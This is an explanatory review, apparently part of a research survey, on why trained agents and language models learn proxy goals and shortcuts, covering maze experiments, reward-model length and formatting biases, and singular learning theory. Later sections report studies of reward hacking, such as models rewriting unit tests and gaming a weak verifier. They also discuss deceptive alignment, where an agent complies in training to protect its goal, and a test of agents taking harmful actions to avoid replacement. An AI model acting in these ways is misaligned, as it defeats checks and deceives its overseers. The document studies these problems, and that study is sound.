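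The thresholds in the three maze games are expressed as shares of levels, but standard training keeps supplying new levels. If a fixed share of those levels are distinguishing, the agent keeps meeting more of them as training continues. The free energy formula then predicts that any share above zero will eventually be enough, so a threshold of 1 or 10 percent partly reflects when the researchers stopped training.

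Their settings imply one new level roughly every 128 training steps. The table uses this rate to estimate how many distinguishing levels each agent met under standard training.

| Game | Training steps | Share of distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels met | What the agent pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | 200 million | 0.1% | 1,600 | Often the dish |
| Dish | 200 million | 1% | 15,600 | The cheese |
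| Dish | 1.5 billion | 0.01% | 1,200 | Still often the dish |
| Dish | 1.5 billion | 0.1% | 11,700 | Mostly the cheese |
| Corner | 200 million | 1% | 15,600 | The corner |
| Corner | 200 million | 10% | 156,000 | The cheese |
| Chests | 400 million | 1% | 31,000 | Too many keys |
| Chests | 400 million | 10% | 312,000 | Chests |

The dish results fit a roughly constant critical count of between 1,600 and 11,700 distinguishing levels. Such a count also explains why 1.5 billion steps did so little when exceptions were rarest. At a share of 0.01 percent, that much training supplied fewer distinguishing levels than the short run did at 0.1 percent. Agents in the corner game needed many more distinguishing levels, so a count measured in one game doesn't carry over to another.

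More data always came with more training steps here, so the constant count doesn't establish that the limit was data. The table would have been the same if the agent had needed 5,000 updates from distinguishing levels rather than 5,000 different levels.

Answering the question with the free energy formula requires a measurement of complexity. Suppose the corner-seeking policy loses about 0.7 on each distinguishing level, and each level counts as one trajectory. At a share of 1 percent, the posterior would still favour the proxy goal at the end of training only if the complexity gap were above roughly 770. Elliott and colleagues measured a gap of about 200 in their open grid. The gap could be above 770 in a maze, which is harder to navigate than an open room, but nobody has measured it.

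The adversarial methods are better evidence that data wasn't the only limit. When 1 percent of the corner game's levels were distinguishing ones, the agent trained with the replay method met perhaps 31,000 of them. That is about twice as many as in standard training, but far fewer than the 156,000 at which standard training succeeded. The replay method mainly changed how often the agent practised on them. The editing method did more with about 16 original levels, though its edits are in effect new data.

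This is consistent with the Bayesian account, because a mix with more distinguishing levels also gives the proxy goal higher regret. It shows that a developer who already has some distinguishing levels may be able to use them more often instead of collecting many more.

Reinforcement learning also has an optimisation problem that training on labelled data avoids. In the training method Elliott and colleagues used, each action's contribution to the update is multiplied by the reward that follows it. If the agent runs to the corner without touching the cheese, the reward is zero and the attempt doesn't change the policy. A distinguishing level therefore helps only when the agent finds the cheese by accident, which happens less often as the agent gets better at running to the corner. The methods in the other maze and CoinRun experiments use a critic, so a result worse than the critic predicted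 can still change the policy. Even then, the update only discourages what the agent did and doesn't show it where the reward was.

This could partly explain why the maze agents needed thousands of distinguishing levels, while some of the language models in earlier sections needed only tens of labelled exceptions. An experimenter could test this by keeping the same number of distinguishing levels and adding a few demonstrations of the mouse reaching the cheese in those levels. If the agents then dropped the proxy goal, they already had enough distinguishing levels.

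## Observations of language models trained on rewards

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and receives a reward for each. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution, or from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. Language models trained this way often pick up habits their developers didn't want, such as padding their answers or overusing lists.

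Such a habit is a shortcut in the sense used so far if it earns slightly less reward than the intended behaviour. This is a near tie, and the free energy formula predicts that training will eventually leave the habit. If the habit earns more, it is the best policy under that reward, and more training with the same reward will only strengthen it. The habit is then due to a flaw in the reward, and complexity isn't needed to explain it.

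### How reward models come to prefer long answers

A reward model scores responses. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has preferred one response to the other. Training lowers the logistic loss from the gradient account, with the margin defined as the preferred response's score minus the other's. A reward model is therefore an ordinary classifier and can learn shortcuts as other classifiers do.

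*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the preference for length on three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogue that a language model wrote to be either better or worse.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
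| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between its scores and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing lengths | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing lengths | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy after adding mismatched answers | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Correlation after adding mismatched answers | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

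Length is a poor predictor in all three datasets, and is wrong far more often than the background in the bird photographs. Its loss can still be close to that of better rules, because people's choices are so noisy that those rules are often wrong too. On WebGPT, a rule that always favours the longer answer with the best fixed confidence has a loss of 0.687, against 0.693 for guessing. A rule that matched the reward model's accuracy of 61.5 percent would have a loss of 0.666. Without noise, a shortcut that failed on 0.3 percent of examples would trail a rule that was always right by about the same gap of 0.02.

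By the free energy formula, a model trained on WebGPT's 19,600 pairs would favour length over the better rule if the complexity gap were above about 40. For RLCD, the threshold is about 600. A shortage of data is therefore a more plausible explanation for reliance on length in WebGPT than in RLCD, although the correlation with length is nearly as high in both. The correlation also overstates the problem, because some longer answers really are better, and the RLCD reward model must use other features to be much more accurate than length alone.

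Singhal and colleagues also recorded the margin on each training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero. Where the reward model was confident, rightly or wrongly, it had usually chosen the longer response. Noisy labels, which can make the gradients from different pairs cancel out, are a more likely explanation than gradient starvation. A pair with a margin near zero still contributes about half the maximum gradient, so the signal for other features had not faded. The analysis excludes the first pass, so it can't show whether the reward model learned length before anything else.

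The last four rows of the table show two attempts to fix the data. Balancing deletes pairs until longer responses lose as often as they win. It removed most of the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack but lowered accuracy, and it barely reduced the preference for length on RLCD. The other method adds pairs in which a poor answer to the right question beats a good answer to a different question. Length doesn't predict the winner in these pairs, and adding them roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy on any dataset. Singhal and colleagues did not vary the number of added pairs, so their results don't give a critical count.

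### Lists, bold text and overcorrection

A reward model can learn a formatting preference from a very small share of its training data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on data without any lists, then tested it on pairs of responses that were identical except that one used a list. It preferred the list in 51 percent of pairs. This rose to 71.5 percent when 0.14 percent of the training data consisted of pairs in which the response with a list was always labeled better, and to 79.5 percent when such pairs made up 1.4 percent. Nothing else in the data contradicted this preference, so the experiment did not test whether a reward model would favor a shortcut over a better rule.

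Real preference data do contain exceptions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. Reward models trained on the dataset also strongly favoured lists, but so did people who judged the same test pairs, so this preference may not be a mistake. The reward models erred more clearly on jargon and vagueness. When two responses differed mainly in one of these, the models' choices differed from most people's more than half the time.

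Bharadwaj and colleagues then created counterexamples by rewriting rejected responses to include a list, jargon or another such feature. Further training on the resulting pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The response with the feature lost in every added pair, so a reward model could fit them by penalising the feature. BERT made a similar mistake when all the added passive sentences had the same answer.

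Some newer reward models have overcorrected for a preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers that averaged either 171 or 477 words. An older model did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, more often picked a wrong answer over a right one when the right one was long.

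### A biased reward model changes the problem

A language model trained on the scores of a biased reward model faces a different problem, because longer answers receive higher rewards. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When they compared answers of similar length, only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained, compared with 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. A chatbot's long answers may therefore have begun with a near tie in the reward model's training, then received higher rewards during the chatbot's own training.

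Zhang and colleagues found that formatting habits grew stronger when a language model trained repeatedly on scores for its own latest responses instead of on one fixed batch. This would be expected if responses with those habits actually received higher scores.

Penalising one habit can encourage another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty shortened a small language model's answers but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. They also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

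### A correct reward and an easier feature

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* reports experiments closer to the situation this account describes, because the reward followed the intended rule. GPT-2, a small early language model, was trained to continue film reviews. It earned reward for a positive continuation if the prompt had the intended feature, and for a negative one otherwise. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating.

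When the two features always occurred together, GPT-2 relied more on the intended feature if it was easier to extract from the pretrained model than the shortcut. The experiments measured relative ease of extraction with the ratio of description lengths that Lovering and colleagues had used for supervised fine-tuning. The harder the intended feature was to extract, the more examples GPT-2 needed in which the features did not occur together before it stopped responding to the shortcut alone. The required share of such examples was 1 percent in one task, 5 percent in another and 50 percent in a third.

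GPT-2 sometimes stopped relying on the shortcut without learning the intended rule. All the exceptions in training contained the shortcut without the intended feature. In several tasks GPT-2 handled such prompts correctly but still failed on prompts with only the intended feature, so it may have learned the exceptions as a special case. In the task that needed 50 percent, it seemed to ignore the intended feature and write negative continuations for every prompt. The analysis left out runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe only training that went reasonably well.

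### Rewards for the final answer only

Models that solve mathematics or logic problems often earn reward only for the final answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that this leads to shortcuts that more data cannot remove. Their theorems and experiment support different parts of this claim.

The first theorem assumes that, once the shortcut is known, correct reasoning adds nothing to a prediction of the reward, so a model that uses only the shortcut can earn full reward. It also assumes that the shortcut is much easier to learn, meaning that it takes far fewer examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that training will favour the shortcut. This preference comes from the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain why networks prefer the shortcut.

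The second theorem says that the error on new problems is at least

(1 − η)δ,

where η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut works and δ is the smallest error it makes on the rest. The number of training examples doesn't appear in this bound. But the proof starts from a model that already follows the shortcut, so it can't show that more data would fail to dislodge one. In a near tie, a larger dataset also contains more exceptions, and the theorem does not cover what happens then.

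The experiment used 472 mathematics problems rewritten to include an altered rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. The shortcut was to use the normal rule. The experiment compared models rewarded for final answers with models whose reward also depended on each step.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy, normal rules | Accuracy, altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
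| | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Rewarding each step clearly helped. But the models had learned the normal rules in pretraining, and the table doesn't include their scores before reward training, so it can't show that rewarding final answers created the habit. The experiment also did not vary the amount of data.

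Models can also learn shortcuts without rewards for final answers. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models to work out what characters in a story believe, using data that contained shortcuts. The models learned the shortcuts and generalised worse under both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Shortcuts that persist, fade or return

Published training curves vary, partly because the rewards differ. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* in which a model has to find a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak automatic check also accepts a list of the individual trains that go east. They trained two identical models, one with this check and one with a stricter check that renames the trains first, which makes such a list useless. The model trained with the weak check began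 listing trains midway through training and did so increasingly often, while the other model almost never did.

A correct rule and a list earn the same reward under the weak check, but in practice writing lists earns more reward, because a model can always write a list but often fails to find the rule. The same behaviour occurs in commercial models, mostly on harder puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave no lists at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest.

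In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model could earn reward by solving programming problems or by rewriting the tests that checked its solutions. It tried rewriting tests early on but mostly failed, then turned to honest solutions between about steps 10 and 25. After that it went back to rewriting tests, this time successfully. The model first dropped the shortcut because it was still earning little reward that way, though the change could easily be mistaken for outgrowing the shortcut.

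A model may also never find a shortcut that would earn reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that removing examples of cheating from the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero throughout later reinforcement learning, although cheating would have earned reward. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. *SimHack* (2026) uses this principle to predict when a model will cheat in half of its responses. Its method estimates from a few earlier runs how rewards strengthen or suppress each kind of behaviour.

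*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) reports the closest match to a shortcut that appears early and then fades. It is a small study of one model that answers multiple-choice questions about videos. Xu shuffled each video's frames and counted how often the model's answer stayed the same. When the model was trained with a reward for correct answers, this share was between 75 and 78 percent until about step 16, then rose quickly to 91 percent and stayed there. Two seeds gave nearly the same curve. The share may have started high because a single frame is enough to answer some questions.

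In another run, Xu subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the model gave an answer that stayed correct after the shuffling. The share still rose to about 89 percent before falling to 67 percent. The model therefore moved towards the shortcut despite the penalty, then partly left it without any change in the reward.

But the penalty also made wrong answers worth more than some right ones. A correct answer in the right format normally earned 1, and a wrong one earned 0.1. With the penalty, a correct answer that stayed correct after the shuffling earned 0. Accuracy was 61 percent with the penalty and 82 percent without it, so the model may have learned partly to avoid right answers instead of making better use of the video.

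Xu also added the penalty for 50 steps at different points in training. The share ended at 60 percent when the penalty began before the rise, but stayed between 78 and 88 percent when the penalty began well after the rise. This result fits the gradient account's prediction that the order of training matters, but it could also mean that 50 steps were too few to undo the shortcut.

### Unpublished data and unmeasured complexity

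Companies mostly keep their training data and rewards private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a commercial model's habit comes from a near tie or from a reward that reinforces it. Helff and colleagues showed that GPT-5-mini listed trains, but they could not show what it had been rewarded for in training.

Complexity is hard to measure even in open models. The GPT-2 experiments estimated description lengths, which partly reflect how fast a network learns. Fein and colleagues count a bias as simple if removing one direction from the reward model's internal activity largely corrects it. By this test, preferences for length and for confident wording are simple, while sycophancy is not. But the test measures how easily a bias can be removed, which may differ from how complex it was to learn. Elliott and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient during reinforcement learning, but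 only for agents in a small grid.

Reward models would be a practical place to start, since some preference datasets are public and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Researchers could vary the number of pairs in which the shorter response is preferred, estimate the local learning coefficient at each dataset size, and check whether the model's preference for length disappears at the size the formula predicts.

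## The argument that intended goals need more data

Singular learning theory has led some researchers to argue that an AI system can end up with the wrong goal even when its developers reward exactly what they want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues made this argument for training in general, and Elliott and colleagues extended it to agents. It runs as follows:

1. In training, some proxy goal does almost as well as the intended goal.
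2. The proxy goal is simpler.
3. When data are limited, training favours the simpler of two goals that do almost equally well.
4. Training may therefore end on the proxy goal.

Neither group predicts this will happen. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the theory as a proof of concept for how a network could learn a bad interpretation of the data during training and perhaps keep it.

Elliott and colleagues state the condition for agents more exactly. Suppose developers call a policy misaligned if its average regret is more than δ. After n trajectories, the posterior can give more weight to a misaligned policy than to the best policy if the misaligned policy's complexity is lower by more than δ · n / log n. With δ at 0.01, the difference has to exceed about 87 after 100,000 trajectories and about 724 after a million. Nobody knows the actual difference for any system larger than a small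 grid game.

### An older argument about proxy goals

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had reached a similar conclusion by informal reasoning. They considered trained models that search for actions that serve an internal objective, and called such a model proxy-aligned if that objective is a proxy goal. For example, a cleaning robot might have the objective of sweeping dusty floors as often as possible. It would keep the floors clean until it had a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again.

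They expected proxies partly because so many objectives fit the same training data that some are probably simpler than the intended one. Proxies can also require less computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip the calculation. The free energy formula doesn't directly include this advantage, because the local learning coefficient doesn't measure how long a network needs to choose an action.

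Hubinger and colleagues also expected a system to become good at pursuing proxies first and to become aligned only later, if at all. They reasoned that gradient descent improves a network piece by piece, and that pursuing the intended goal may require everything that pursuing the proxy requires, plus a model of how the proxy serves the goal.

### Does the intended goal fit the training data best?

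Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the intended behaviour is the single best fit to the training data. This rules out exact ties, which may be common. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns reward when the lamp lights. An agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants light will both press the button. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp, but training selects agents by their behaviour, which is the same for both. More examples with working buttons would not break the tie, though a single example with a disconnected button could start to break it.

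The assumption also rules out objectives that favour something the developers didn't intend. One example is a reward model that gives long answers higher scores. Another is a set of labels that an unintended rule predicts best, as in the coloured-digit task with edge patterns.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't express what they want precisely enough to avoid flawed objectives. They expect strong optimisation of such an objective to make behaviour worse by the developers' own standards, and call for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose systems. This is nearly the opposite of the advice to train for longer on more data. The two recommendations apply to different cases, and a developer who follows the wrong one could do harm.

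### Is the intended goal really more complex?

As with grammar, pretraining may already have supplied much of what a model needs to represent the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that a goal is hard to describe mainly when the system's input contains little information about it. Early humans could not infer that DNA existed, so evolution could have made them care about their genes only by building in a model of DNA. A language model, by contrast, has plenty of evidence about what people want.

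Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested how much earlier knowledge affects what a model learns from fine-tuning. They trained two copies of a model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same stated cheese preferences. One set of documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, the other to a liking for American culture. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The cheese data fitted both values, so the earlier documents determined which one each copy adopted.

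In a more realistic test, the same researchers measured how often models acting as a company's email agent took harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Models that had first read documents about the intended behaviour needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same result, depending on the model and the type of data. This is the expected result if the documents had narrowed the complexity gap. However, the documents totalled 41 million tokens, so the reduction applies only to fine-tuning data. With one of the two models, fine-tuning on examples that included written reasoning eventually achieved the same result without the documents.

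Pretraining can also make a proxy easier to learn. A model that understands what people want probably also understands what the people grading its answers will approve of. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an artificial case in which, when a task was hard to learn, narrow fine-tuning on an unwanted behaviour seemed to spread that behaviour to other subjects only if the pretraining data had included examples of it. Rich prior knowledge therefore weakens the claim that proxies are simpler, but doesn't reverse it.

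### Whether goals learned early survive

Training that first reaches a simple proxy can later leave it. In Elliott and colleagues' view, a later phase can replace the underlying algorithm, as when their agent stopped heading for the corner and went straight to the cheese. They contrast this with a common assumption that later policies refine and add to earlier ones.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* suggests that gradient starvation would help early goals last, while a more efficient circuit that appears late in training could wipe them out. If early goals last, developers can inspect a model halfway through training and correct it then, but if later phases replace them, a reassuring result at that point is weak evidence about the finished model. The essay takes no firm position on which happens. A commenter suggested that the answer differs between training processes, which would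 let developers choose whether training is path-dependent. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers the two possibilities separately because researchers understand so little about which solutions training prefers.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that early training had strong effects. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them on another object in a second stage. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Swapping the two stages could also change the agents' final preferences considerably.

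In those runs, though, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so an agent that still liked the old object was not penalised for it. Similarly, Lubana and colleagues' networks were not penalised for continuing to respond to a box that was absent from the fine-tuning images. The runs therefore show only that the agents' preferences lasted through training that never penalised them.

A study of opinions in language models supports the same conclusion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion at many points in training. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. One model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, most of it within the first tenth of fine-tuning. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers usually changed stances less, and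 the researchers found that the two answers in a typical pair expressed almost the same values. When they built pairs with clearly different values, the same kind of training reshaped the models' stances. They call the changes from ordinary pairs minimal, but one training method raised support on climate change by 0.27.

A behaviour can also disappear without training on any example that contradicts it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless supervised fine-tuning could erase a behaviour that earlier training had installed while preserving the model's abilities. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), networks learned from human data to follow a constraint, then trained in a setting that rewarded only finishing the task. One network that kept replaying the human data during this second stage broke the constraint about 12 percent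 of the time. Without replay, the rate was at least 99.9 percent. Learning the constraint first did not protect it unless the network kept training on the human data.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for but didn't find path dependence within a single round of fine-tuning. They varied the learning schedule while fine-tuning models on narrow data that made them broadly misaligned. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model with a similar or lower training loss, though a wider search could still find one that does. The models' internal activity before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned their answers would be afterwards, so the starting point seems to have mattered more than the path training took.

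### More data, more informative data and more training

"More data" can mean several things, and the free energy formula gives them different effects.

| What developers add | What changes in the formula | Expected effect on a simpler proxy goal |
|---|---|---|
| More examples from the same mix | The number of examples | Removes it eventually in a near tie, strengthens it in an exact tie |
| Examples on which the two goals differ | Mainly the loss gap | Removes it with far fewer examples |
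| More passes through the same examples | Nothing | Removes it only if training had not caught up with the posterior |

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for separating the first two rows. In its task, a language model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter whose rules for sharing out work don't involve price. The researchers first trained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about dispatchers who had one of these two motives, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

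When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose by price 92 percent of the time. Thousands of ambiguous examples had largely preserved each motive. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the other motive, the rates fell to 13 and 46 percent respectively.

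The fall was larger when the new examples favoured price, which is presumably the simpler motive. That fits the complexity argument, but most conditions had only one training run, and the model may have associated trade with profit before the experiment began. If 164 informative examples can displace a proxy goal, a similar number of mistaken ones could also displace the intended goal.

Extra training on fixed data addresses a separate problem. Maier and colleagues divide a model's shortfall into approximation error (the network can't represent the best solution), estimation error (the data is limited) and optimisation error (training is imperfect). More passes over the same data can reduce only optimisation error. They treat all three errors as never negative, but optimisation error can be negative because they measure it on the real distribution instead of the training set. A model whose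 training stops early can do better on the real distribution than the model that fits the training set best, so more training sometimes makes the total error worse.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that finding informative examples becomes exponentially harder as the intended goal becomes more complex. If a goal takes k bits to state, roughly 2^k goals are shorter, and for each one, training has to include a situation that counts against it. But one situation can count against many of these proxies at once. If each new situation eliminated half of the remaining proxies, about k situations would be enough. The difficulty is exponential only if the proxies fail in different, rare situations.

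Informative examples also work only while a model's behaviour reveals its goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible exception, deceptive alignment, in which a model understands the training objective and follows it so that training won't change the model's goal. They illustrate it with an agent that prefers corner B, although training rewards corner A. The agent faces five episodes, and training can change it only after the first two. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and then to B, it reaches B three times.

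Such an agent gives the right answer on every training example, so more or better-chosen examples would do little to change its goal. Hubinger and colleagues say the goal could then "crystallize". An agent would behave this way only if it had a goal that extends beyond the current episode, understood what training selects for and expected training to stop. If such agents can arise, the early part of training would be especially important. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests giving models good values before fine-tuning so that they are less likely to acquire a bad goal early and then protect it, but leaves testing this to future work.

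### The conjecture about seeking resources

Elliott and colleagues also propose that the preference for simplicity could favour agents that seek resources or control. An agent trained in many environments would do best by recognising each one and acting to suit it. But acquiring resources is useful in a wide range of environments, and a policy built around it might be simpler than a long list of tailored policies. The posterior could then put more weight on the resource-seeking policy despite its higher regret. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues likewise suggest that large networks may pick up such strategies as patterns that recur throughout their data.

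Neither group tested this, and the claim about complexity could easily be wrong. An agent that gathers resources still has to complete its tasks to earn reward, so it needs many of the same skills as the tailored agent. A general rule such as "work out what this task requires and do it" might also cover every environment without a long list.

The effect of more data also depends on whether every environment needs its own addition to the tailored policy. If every environment did, new environments would increase the complexity gap along with the amount of data, so more attempts in each environment would help but more environments would not. If the environments shared a general solution, adding new ones could favour that solution.

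### Can testing replace a theory?

If developers can detect and correct proxy goals, they might not need to know why models learn them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning has reached its current abilities with almost no theory of how internal structure affects generalisation. Many remedies for shortcuts also came from experiments. For example, Langosco and colleagues found, without estimating complexity, that moving the coin in 2 percent of levels made their agents much better at reaching it.

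Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply by pointing to the history of the steam engine. Engineers first improved it by trial and error. As they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led governments to investigate, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. The researchers expect advanced AI to push the world into similarly unfamiliar conditions, where earlier tests are a poor guide. The analogy supports developing a theory, though it doesn't show that this particular theory is right. Testing can still be useful under this analogy, since engineers learned from the accidents where their understanding was inadequate.

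The trading-crew experiment shows how testing can fail. In ordinary conversation, the model fine-tuned on 2 percent contrary examples discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as the model trained without such examples, but it mostly chose crews by price. Baines and colleagues noticed the difference because they had built cases in which price and the charter conflicted, which was easy because they had designed both motives.

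Other critics think the understanding that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want may be out of reach, and would put the effort into safeguards for deployed systems and into policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that it may be, but point out that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside large language models. To improve on testing, a theory would have to let researchers find a proxy goal before anyone had thought of the test that exposes it. The free energy formula can't yet do that, because it compares solutions that researchers have already identified.
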